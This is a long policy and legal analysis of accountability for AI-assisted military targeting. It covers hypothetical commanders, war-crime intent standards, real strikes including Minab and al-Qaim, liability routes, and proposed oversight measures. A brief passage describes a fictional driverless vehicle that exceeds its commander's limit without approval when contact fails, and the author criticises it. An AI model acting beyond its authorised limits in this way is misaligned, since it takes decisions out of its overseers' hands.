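Suppose the analyst attaches footage from that afternoon showing children in the yard and washing on the roof, and she notes that the building looks inhabited. The commander opens the file, which the computer log records, and still approves the attack.

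The footage should have changed his view of the score. If 87 is an accurate probability, the odds that the building is a weapons store are 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. Suppose that footage shows children and washing at three homes in four but at only one weapons store in 20, which makes such scenes 15 times as common at homes. Dividing 6.7 by 15 gives odds of about 0.45 to 1, or a 31% chance that the building is a weapons store. (This assumes that the software had not already taken the children and washing into account.) No court would expect a commander to do this sum, but he could no longer reasonably rely on the 87.

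If the person who approved the strike concluded that the building was only a home, a prosecutor could charge him with intentionally attacking civilians and a civilian object. The prosecutor would have to prove that he understood the footage, and the machine's score would be no defence because he no longer believed it. If he thought there were weapons under the bedrooms, the better charge would be launching an excessive attack. The prosecutor would have to prove he knew that the civilian deaths would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the weapons.

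The person who approved the recommendation may also have seen the footage, realised that the building might well be a home and decided not to think about it further. That would be reckless, which meets the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard but perhaps not the International Criminal Court's. A US court martial could convict him of dereliction of duty without proof of intent or recklessness, because he had a specific warning and time to follow it up.

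The analyst did her job, and there would be little basis for charging her unless she later helped with an attack that she knew was aimed at a home. But the commander's superiors could face charges under command responsibility if he committed a war crime and they learned about the footage but did nothing.

### A commander with 20 seconds and no warning

Now suppose there is no footage. The commander sees the score, a map and an old photograph of the roof. Sixty other files are waiting, and his superiors expect him to spend 20 seconds on each. He approves the attack, honestly believing that the building is a weapons store.

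His mistake would probably defeat both charges under the Rome Statute. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew of a serious risk. This is possible, because an officer who knows that he isn't really checking may also know that he will approve some homes. But he would have a good answer if his superiors had told him that other staff had already verified every target. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that liability may depend on whether the operator's reliance was justified given the system's known limitations.

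A charge of dereliction would depend largely on whether the commander could have taken longer. If he could have put the file aside until morning without consequence, a reasonable officer would have done so. If his orders gave him 20 seconds and punished delays, he has a strong defence, and investigators should turn to whoever gave those orders. That superior would not be liable under command responsibility if the commander committed no crime. A prosecutor could still charge the superior with dereliction, but would have to prove that the superior had a duty to make verification possible and negligently set a pace that prevented it.

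### A commander who followed a tested procedure

In this version, a general's staff test the software on 200 flagged buildings whose real use they know, and find that 20 are civilian. The general then plans 1,000 strikes and orders commanders to approve any building that scores at least 85 and is not on the no-strike list. His staff tell him that half an hour of recent footage would expose about half of the errors, but he decides this would take too long. The commander in the invented strike receives the checklist but not the test results, and he follows every step.

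At that error rate, the general should expect to bomb about 100 civilian buildings. A sample of 200 leaves some uncertainty, but even a low estimate would be about 65. Analysts would need 500 hours to review half an hour of footage for each of the 1,000 targets, and their work would spare about 50 buildings, or one for every ten hours. The general would struggle to argue that this review was not feasible unless the strikes were very urgent.

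The commander has committed no obvious offence. He made an honest mistake, had no reason to distrust the procedure and did not neglect his duty.

A prosecutor might still be able to charge the general. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* lists perpetration through another person among the ways international law can hold someone responsible for a crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute allows this even if the other person isn't criminally responsible, so the commander's innocence would not protect the general.

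However, the prosecutor would have to prove that the general intended to attack civilians or civilian objects. He would reply that he intended 1,000 attacks on weapons stores. Like the officer who sends drones among 200 buses, he was virtually certain of hitting civilians' property but couldn't say which. Bo notes that the International Criminal Court has required direct intent for crimes of this kind, so the general's reply might succeed there. It would be much weaker under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, because he knew of a serious risk and rejected an affordable way to reduce it. Dereliction would be even easier to prove if he had a duty to set up adequate checks and at least negligently failed to do so.

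Scharf and Bazzy propose two ways of reaching people like the general. Courts could treat the software as a "digital subordinate", so that a superior would be liable for what he should have known about it. They could also treat it as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict as accessories people who knowingly contributed to its unlawful results. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault.

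Both proposals are hard to fit within existing law. A "digital subordinate", like a drone, cannot be guilty of a crime, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that software has no intent. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. For accessory liability, Scharf and Bazzy rely on the 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. But Katanga helped a group that had a criminal purpose, whereas the commander, the analysts and the general in the tested procedure may all have been trying to hit weapons stores.

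### How knowledge gets divided

The general at least knew the error rate. In many organisations, nobody might know enough to see the danger. The invented strike could have happened like this:

- A developer knows that the software is wrong about one building in four when its images are more than six months old.
- A data analyst knows that the images of this town are eight months old, but has never seen the developer's tests.
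- The commander approving the attack knows that the building is the target for tonight, but knows nothing about either problem.
- His superior knows that the strike could wait a week, but has no reason to postpone it.

Anyone who knew all four facts would probably have asked for a new picture. But a criminal court cannot combine four people's knowledge, just as it cannot combine their carelessness. Scharf and Bazzy note that even the system's developers may each understand only part of it.

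Laws that punish negligence deal with this better, because they also cover what someone should have found out. A prosecutor could ask whose job it was to tell the data analyst about the six-month limit. An officer who had that job and neglected it might be guilty of dereliction. If nobody had the job, whoever organised the work may be at fault, though a court might find it hard to say which strike resulted from that person's negligence.

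Scharf and Bazzy think accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how these systems work. But they would apply it only to "knowing" contributions, so a developer who tested a system would still be at greater risk of liability than a colleague who avoided testing it.

### The moral crumple zone

Even if courts acquit the commander who had only 20 seconds, he may still get most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility for an accident to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers.

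One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly after automation had done most of the flying for long periods. Bo cites research on how control in aviation increasingly moved to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. She also discusses "forced errors", which earlier choices elsewhere in the system made inevitable.

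In the 20-second version, the log would record the commander's name and the time of his approval, but it might not record who decided that he should review sixty files in 20 minutes. His force could discipline him, announce that the strike was a human error and keep using the software in the same way. The internal American report on the Minab school strike attributed it to human error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that it may be wrong to separate such errors from the AI systems that shape how staff process intelligence.

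The mental element of war crimes, usually intent or knowledge, gives the commander some protection. He is more likely to lose his career than to go to prison. An accountability gap and a moral crumple zone can therefore exist in the same case, with no court convicting anyone of the killing and a junior officer taking the blame for a pace that his superiors set.

The idea doesn't excuse everyone who sits closest to the machine. The commander who ignored the footage had good information and the power to stop the attack, so blaming him would be fair. The chapter *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) distinguishes between soldiers who do wrong, those who can't be responsible for their actions, and good soldiers whom a military has "cooked" by putting them in an impossible position. It warns that the people who create, deploy and maintain decision systems may face little accountability. In the tested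 procedure, the commander, unlike the general, is "cooked".

### Whether existing military law is enough

West thinks concerns about an accountability gap are overblown. She would ask whether a commander reasonably understood how a weapon operates, used it as intended and in accordance with the law of war, and met his obligations if something went wrong. Whether a human was in the loop matters much less to her. Filler likewise argues that any gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology.

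The tested procedure is a good case for their view, because a senior officer made a deliberate choice and his staff wrote down the consequences. West's exception for blameless failures doesn't cover the general. She thinks that, without human fault, nobody is criminally liable for malfunctions (unforeseeable hardware failures) or errors (unforeseeable software failures). But the general's staff had measured the error rate, so these failures were foreseeable. His analysts could also have identified targets more accurately with half an hour of footage, so by West's comparison he should not have relied on the software alone.

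West holds that a commander who relies on AI in such circumstances is liable for violating the law of war, even if no civilian dies. But not every such violation is a war crime. She argues that a commander who fails her questions would be criminally liable when "a war crime ensues". The court would still have to decide whether the general's bombings were war crimes or mistakes, so her test doesn't guarantee a conviction.

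Filler relies on a broader kind of accountability. His example is a US Navy captain whose ship is in a collision caused by negligence while she is asleep in her cabin. The navy removes her from command because she is responsible for how the ship operates even when she is asleep. The general's superiors could likewise remove him for the procedure he chose, without proving that he intended to kill anyone. Existing military law therefore provides a way to hold him to account, but losing a command is a much lighter penalty than a conviction for the deaths of dozens of families.

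Part of this problem is older than AI. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* attributes it to the law of war's unclear treatment of mistakes. If the general had relied on human informants who were wrong 10% of the time, a prosecutor would have had the same difficulty proving intent. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller therefore argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. In the general's case, the gap may even be smaller, because few armies have test results for their informants. Filler similarly points out that AI systems can keep records, which provide evidence against the people who use them.

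Bo replies to Heller that the existing gap is no reason to accept another one, and that AI adds new layers of decisions in which responsibility can be lost. She expects courts to focus less on direct intent and more on whether the accused could foresee the risk. That would make the general easier to convict. But when she wrote in May 2025, no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

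Military discipline also depends on superiors being willing to use it. They can punish the commander without admitting that the procedure was flawed. To punish the general, they would have to call the procedure negligent, and some of them may have seen the 10% figure and approved it too.

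## What investigations, compensation and state responsibility have delivered

Militaries were lenient about mistaken strikes long before AI played much part in targeting. Three strikes from the past decade are a useful baseline because people chose the targets and the mistakes became too public to ignore. No public evidence shows that AI nominated any of the targets.

| Strike | Deaths | Official finding | Punishments | Payments |
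|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, October 2015 (US) | 42 | Human error and equipment failure; breaches of the law of war, but no war crime | 16 people, all administrative | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury, $5.7 million for the building |
| Car in Kabul, August 2021 (US) | 10, including 7 children | Honest mistake; no breach of the law | None | Offered; amount undisclosed |
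| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, April 2024 (Israel) | 7 | Grave mistake, contrary to standing procedures | 2 officers dismissed from their posts, 3 reprimanded | None announced by August 2024 |

In Kunduz, an American gunship crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft's targeting system pointed them to an open field, so they searched by eye for a building that matched the description and settled on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The charity had given US forces the hospital's coordinates, but the crew had taken off without the no-strike list. They fired for about half an hour and kept firing after hospital staff phoned American officers to report the attack.

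The US military's inquiry found that some personnel had broken the law of war. General Joseph Votel, who then headed CENTCOM, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The punishments ranged from counselling to removal from command, and nobody faced a court martial. If all 42 families received the standard condolence payment, they got $252,000 in total, less than a twentieth of what the Pentagon set aside for the hospital building.

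In Kabul, drone operators followed Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of an American aid group, for about eight hours before striking his white Toyota, convinced that he worked for the Islamic State. The Pentagon defended the strike for 19 days before admitting the mistake. The air force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time. The defence secretary accepted his commanders' advice to punish no one.

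The Israeli military acted faster after its drones hit three World Central Kitchen cars, one after another. The charity had cleared its route, but officers thought they had seen gunmen get into the cars. The military dismissed a colonel and a major within four days. Australia sent Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, to examine the case, and he thought the response was largely sufficient. Military prosecutors were still considering charges when he reported that August.

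Unlike these victims, most victims of air strikes have neither an employer with a press office nor reporters who retrace the strike. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan wrote in the New York Times about some 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm in the air war against the Islamic State. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

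### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for an attack that killed three of its soldiers in Jordan. One missile destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away.

Later that month CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. In a joint investigation with a British newspaper, published as *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars connected the two facts and asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication" that AI was used in the targeting, then said the military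 had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

Both answers could be true if the investigation never looked into the matter. Airwars says the hundreds of such assessments it has read don't examine the technology used to choose a target. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the law professor Jessica Dorsey takes the second answer to mean that the military keeps no record of what information led to a strike. Alternatively, the military may have records that the spokesperson couldn't see. Either way, nobody outside the military can establish whether software proposed the car as a target.

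Proof that AI was involved in the strike would not by itself show that an AI error killed al-Rawi. The missile hit the car, and CENTCOM maintains that its analysts made no mistakes in vetting the target or estimating the collateral damage. If the car was the intended target, investigators would need to find out whether anyone had checked who was standing beside it. If it was the wrong car, the software might have misled the analysts. The military has not published enough information to establish which happened.

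The official record does not make clear how many people died. A coalition report from December 2024 admitted two civilian deaths but, as Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes, did not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. A Pentagon report from July 2025 recorded the death of one man. One local source listed al-Rawi among an armed brigade's "martyrs", but most sources said he belonged to no such group.

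A US Air Force general sent his family a two-line letter of condolence that did not explain the strike or explicitly accept responsibility for it. They say they have received no money from the United States. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered them 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house.

### The school in Minab

The software's role is better documented in the strike on the Minab school on 28 February 2026, in which commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data. The death toll is still uncertain. By November Iranian officials put it at 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, which is fewer than state media first reported. The United States has not confirmed a figure.

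The most detailed account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry. They said the site was still recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare the list from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff also expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why.

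If this is right, people, not the AI, mistook a school for a base, and they did so years earlier. The mistake went uncorrected even though an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them, in a system that was not connected to the main target database. In 2026, the staff assumed the record was sound because the software flagged no problem, and so they failed to question it.

Palantir told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. The original version apparently lacked this useful check, but nobody has shown that the check would have caught this record.

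A slower, human process might not have caught it either. The Pentagon expanded its civilian-harm capability after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number of specialists by about 90%. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the school, and the officials told the Los Angeles Times it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. Reviewers would at least have had good material, since Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the walled-off school.

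Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike. In early March, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported that military investigators also believed this. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

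By October the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But a Pentagon official still described the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days would not start until it ended. By late November the Pentagon had not published the report or announced any punishment or payment.

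Outside investigators have gone further. On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the mission as saying that the attackers were aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That wording describes recklessness, which was enough for the Yugoslavia tribunal but may not be for the International Criminal Court.

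The mission's standard of proof is also well below that of a criminal trial. According to Reuters, the mission found that the Americans had acted on a report that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without properly verifying it, whereas the officials described an outdated database entry. Both may have existed, but if the tip was decisive, Maven probably mattered less than the officials suggested.

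The findings are not legally binding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, the UN body that set up the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

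### Suing the military or its supplier

Families who get nothing from an inquiry might sue in a civil court, where they would not have to prove a crime. *Mind the Gap*, a Human Rights Watch report, argues in part that they would lose. It covers fully autonomous weapons under American law as of 2015, but the immunity it describes protects the military whether or not a person approved the strike.

The US government can't be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many ordinary wrongs, but three of its exceptions cover nearly every strike abroad. The government keeps its immunity for policy choices (which probably include the choice of weapon), for combat activities in wartime, and for claims that arise in a foreign country. Courts have applied the foreign-country exception even where officials planned the operation inside the United States. A suit over Minab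 would therefore fail even if the families could prove staff in Florida had been careless.

Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and the makers of the USS Vincennes's air-defence system after the ship shot down the airliner. An American court dismissed the claims because the ship had been engaged in combat. Contractors are also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company did not hide a danger it knew about.

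This second defence is weaker when the military buys a standard product or approves a design without scrutiny. A lawyer might argue that Maven is partly a standard product, since Palantir sells similar software to businesses. But Palantir could still rely on the immunity for combat activities.

Even if a court set all immunity aside, the families would still have to prove a defect. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect, because sound brakes don't fail. Human Rights Watch points out that a court can't make the same inference when a weapon kills civilians, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths and a weapon that works perfectly may cause them. The families would need experts to examine the software, which the government could call a state secret.

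Plaintiffs could instead argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous and that a safer one was available. Human Rights Watch thought this would be hard while there were few similar weapons to compare. The check that Palantir added to Maven after Minab looks like a safer design, but under American rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later improvement to prove that a product was defective. They can use it to show that the improvement was feasible, if the company denies that.

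Under a no-fault scheme, families would only have to show that the weapon had harmed them, and the government that used it would pay, much as the United States compensates people injured by vaccines. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this. It also argues that compensation isn't accountability, because nobody has to admit wrongdoing or bear blame, and the payment does little to deter future strikes.

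That fairly describes condolence payments, which militaries make without accepting fault. But the al-Rawi family received neither an admission nor a payment, and payment alone would still have left them better off. A government might treat payment as the end of the matter, but a law could guard against this by requiring an investigation whether or not the family accepts the money.

### When the state itself must answer

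A state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if no individual is found guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. It must then make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. The Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do.

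Attributing an AI-assisted strike to a state is therefore easy. If American sailors launched the missiles at Minab, the launch was an act of the United States, whether the target came from an analyst, a database or Maven. The government could not escape responsibility by blaming Palantir. It is also less of a problem that four people in the invented strike each knew only one part of the danger, because all of them worked for the same state or on its behalf.

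Breach is harder to prove, because a state that did everything feasible to verify a target and still bombed a home may have broken no rule. The warnings in the database and the satellite images make a strong case for a breach at Minab. The United States found violations of the law of war in its own inquiry into Kunduz, but it made condolence payments there without describing them as reparation it owed.

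In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a way to close the remaining gap in accountability. A tort is a civil wrong that obliges the wrongdoer to compensate the victim. Crootof observed that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, which leaves no one to convict. She would hold the state liable for such serious violations because it chose to use a weapon that is effective but unpredictable. She modeled this on how domestic tort law developed to deal with industrial accidents.

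In a second article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to both lawful and unlawful strikes. The state would pay because its attack had harmed civilians, whether or not an officer's mistake was reasonable.

Such liability could give a force a financial reason to do more review. The general with the tested procedure in the earlier example skipped 500 hours of review that would have spared about 50 civilian buildings. If his government owed $250,000 for each of them, the review would have saved $12.5 million, or $25,000 for every hour of an analyst's time. But the bill for all 100 buildings he expected to hit would be $25 million, roughly the price of ten Tomahawk missiles, and a rich state could pay that and carry on. War torts would therefore do more to guarantee compensation for victims than to restrain a major power, unless the sums were much larger or the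 payments publicly embarrassing.

### Looking for a court

A more basic objection to both Crootof's proposal and existing law is that victims seldom have anywhere to enforce a claim. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, and only if both have consented. When Iran sued there over Flight 655, it relied partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability. That averages about $249,000 per victim, some 40 times the standard payment for a death at Kunduz. The United States has since withdrawn from the treaty, so Iran can't use it to bring a case over Minab.

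National courts are usually closed to victims as well. Italian judges had let victims of Nazi Germany's crimes sue the German state, but in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Germany was immune from such suits, even for grave violations. Victims who sue a state in its own courts face other obstacles. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike near Kunduz (a separate event from the hospital attack), and the next year Germany agreed to pay victims about $500,000. When relatives sued for more, Germany's highest civil court held in 2016 that the law on official liability doesn't cover German forces' combat operations abroad.

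Families from Minab have sued for damages in Tehran. According to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*, the judge considers the court to have jurisdiction, and the defendants did not appear although the court had served them twice. The court had not reached a verdict by late November. It may well find for the families, but it has no obvious way to make the United States pay, and courts in other countries would probably treat the American government as immune.

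Iran's vice-president for legal affairs also claims the government has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was relaying Iranian state television, and no independent source has confirmed the filings. The American suit would face all three exceptions in the Tort Claims Act.

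He said Iran was also considering the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so Iran would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. That could expose its own officials, whom the same UN mission accuses of crimes against humanity.

### How much of the gap is new

The five strikes show that each obstacle facing the families from Minab existed before AI-assisted targeting. At Kunduz and Kabul, too, nobody meant to kill civilians, the military investigated itself, and no one stood trial. The relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 had already found that an American court would not hear their claims. Five strikes are too few to measure how AI affects accountability, especially when AI's role in one of them is unproved.

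This weakens any argument against AI that assumes human decisions normally lead to punishment. An earlier hypothetical comparison assumed that courts would convict someone for ten of every 100 unlawful deaths caused by human crews. That rate seems too high for mistaken air strikes, since Khan's 1,300 files recorded no disciplinary action. Some of this leniency is defensible, because the law doesn't punish reasonable mistakes and officers who expect punishment for every error have a reason to hide their errors. But these reasons don't justify leniency over Kunduz, where the military's own investigators found breaches of the law.

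AI hinders accountability mostly by making it harder to work out what went wrong. After Kunduz, investigators could reconstruct how the crew chose the hospital. After al-Qaim, the military said it couldn't tell whether software had been involved. At Minab, staff relied on a check that Maven's maker says was never its responsibility, so each side can blame the other. A determined government could still punish someone or pay the families, but these difficulties give reluctant governments more excuses not to.

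Faster targeting also produces more mistakes to investigate. If one target in 200 is a mistake, a force that strikes 20 targets a day makes one such mistake every ten days, while a force that strikes 1,000 makes five a day. Each mistake requires investigators, witnesses and someone to contact the family. Pentagon officials decided to use AI to increase the number of strikes and, in the same period, to leave CENTCOM with one specialist in civilian harm.

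## Measures meant to keep approval real and responsibility traceable

Some failures of human approval start in testing, months before a strike, and others appear only when investigators look for records. The table lists ten measures against these failures, in the order they would take effect.

| When | Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Testing for the setting | Software that worked elsewhere makes confident mistakes here | Delay and testing staff |
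| Before use | Published error tolerance | A force accepts many errors without having to defend the number | Political exposure |
| Before use | Named officer for the threshold | The approver takes the blame for a superior's choice | Risk to senior careers |
| During use | Evidence independent of the machine | Reviewers check the software against itself | Drones, analysts and hours |
| During use | Minimum review time | Approval becomes a reflex | Seconds or minutes per attack |
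| During use | Cap on approvals per reviewer | Reviewers tire and stop looking | More reviewers or fewer strikes |
| During use | Refusal without penalty | Reviewers approve to satisfy superiors | Some lawful targets escape |
| Afterwards | Logs of what the approver saw | Nobody can reconstruct the decision | Secrecy risks, some storage |
| Afterwards | Audits of random samples | Mistakes that nobody reports stay hidden | Investigators and access |
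| Afterwards | Investigations of designers and buyers | Inquiries stop at the operator | Time and suppliers' cooperation |

The US Congress has considered several of these measures for its fiscal year 2027 defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed in July and that the House passed its own version the same month. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking for such rules in *Congress Should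 Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### Before use

Software trained on one landscape may fail in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, gives the example of Maven, whose early training data came from the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven was of little use for tracking refugees there, so the Americans had to add satellite images of Ukraine.

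ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" that lists its training data, the conditions in which it works, its known failures and the uses it is not certified for. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) also calls for suppliers to prove compliance with the law before a purchase, and for a new legal review whenever a system's use changes. Maven began as a tool for analysing video and its operators later adapted it for targeting, so a legal review of the video tool would not cover its use in targeting.

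The Senate draft assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the bill could create a duty that the office lacks the staff to carry out.

Thorough testing also delays new systems. Human Rights Watch notes that Britain signed the contract for ASGARD, a digital targeting network, in January 2025 and had a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. The organization accepts that forces may improve software step by step, but not by testing it on real people. Assaad and Dorsey concede that no dataset can capture every aspect of a battlefield, so even patient testing has limits. A force would have to test again when the fighting moves from open country into a town.

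Test results are of little use until someone decides how many errors are too many. The Israeli officers' account suggests that their military accepted a 10% error rate for Lavender without telling the public. If a government had to publish the error rate it accepts, it would have to defend that figure. The government might promise to suspend a system if audits find that more than 1% of approved targets were civilian. At that rate, a force striking 1,000 targets a day could still hit ten civilian targets a day, so the promise should also limit the total number of errors.

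The law of war requires a judgment about each attack and permits no set number of mistakes, so a tolerance for errors can only be a rule for when to stop using a system. An enemy would learn little from a published tolerance, but fighters could use a published threshold score or list of suspicious traits to avoid being flagged. ARI's model card would give Congress some of the information it needs to set a tolerance, but would not itself limit how often a known failure may occur.

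Someone also has to answer for the threshold. In the earlier example of a tested procedure, a general set the threshold, but each strike was recorded under a commander's name. A force could require the general to sign an order stating the threshold, the test results he had seen and the order's expiry date. A prosecutor could then establish what the general knew. This requirement would take almost no time in battle, though senior officers have an obvious reason to resist it.

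Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" to the Senate's draft defense bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The draft assigns that responsibility to "commanders and operators". Because it names both, a force could comply and still put the blame on the operator.

### Command instead of control

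A more ambitious proposal would base human responsibility on the instructions a commander gives beforehand. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who took the idea from the advance directives patients write about their medical care.

Their own version comes from mission command, in which a commander sets out the purpose, limits and desired result and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. A machine would act on its own within such limits. They argue that direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. They also think direct control is a poor fit for armed forces, which already assign responsibility through command.

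A fictional rescue illustrates this. A commander has to get an unconscious soldier to surgery, and aircraft can't reach him, so the commander loads him into a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden from the enemy. He orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

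Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, but it is much less reassuring as a model for a strike. The vehicle passed a limit because it couldn't reach the commander, who approved the decision afterwards but could still have ordered it back. If a drone that had lost contact attacked a convoy just outside its permitted area because this seemed to fit the commander's intent, he couldn't undo the harm to the people in the convoy. The paper also reports no experiment measuring how often machines interpret a commander's intent correctly.

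The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. An officer who confines drones to one field for five minutes would lack control by that definition, though she might have it under the broader definitions that many states prefer.

The proposal is least convincing on accountability, which Hepworth and colleagues would place with the military unit as a whole. A court can't convict a unit, so investigators would still need to identify the officer who set the limits. Commanders can give human subordinates latitude partly because those subordinates will answer for misusing it, which a machine won't do. Meaningful human command would be an improvement if a commander signed each set of limits and the machine couldn't loosen them.

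### Evidence the software did not supply

During use, a reviewer needs a way to find out when the software is wrong. Human Rights Watch warns that without one, the reviewer is applying the law to a picture of the situation that may contain errors not visible on the screen. Fresh footage or a human source can expose some of them. The earlier experiments indirectly support giving reviewers such a check, since participants did better with a guide to consult. These checks take considerable resources, because a drone watching one building for half an hour can't watch another.

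In its June 2026 recommendations, Human Rights Watch joins the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". States would lift the moratorium once they had excluded unreliable and unlawfully gathered data, limited the speed and scale of operations to what users can handle, and made the systems predictable and traceable.

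The rule's effect depends on how strictly "basis" is read. On a strict reading, software could not nominate targets at all, and armies would have to return to targeting cells with hundreds or thousands of people. A looser reading would let software nominate a building as long as the approval rested on other evidence. Armed forces would accept the looser rule more readily, but they could also evade it more easily, by claiming that a glance at a video was the real basis for the strike.

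War on the Rocks proposes a second AI system that would act as a "red team", constantly challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This would take little of the reviewer's time, and it might catch an old image or a record that contradicts the nomination. But if both systems use the same eight-month-old image, they will both miss a family that moved in last week. Someone still has to get a new image, even if the red team can help a reviewer see where to look.

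### Five seconds to intervene

ARI makes the most specific proposal on decision time. It wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

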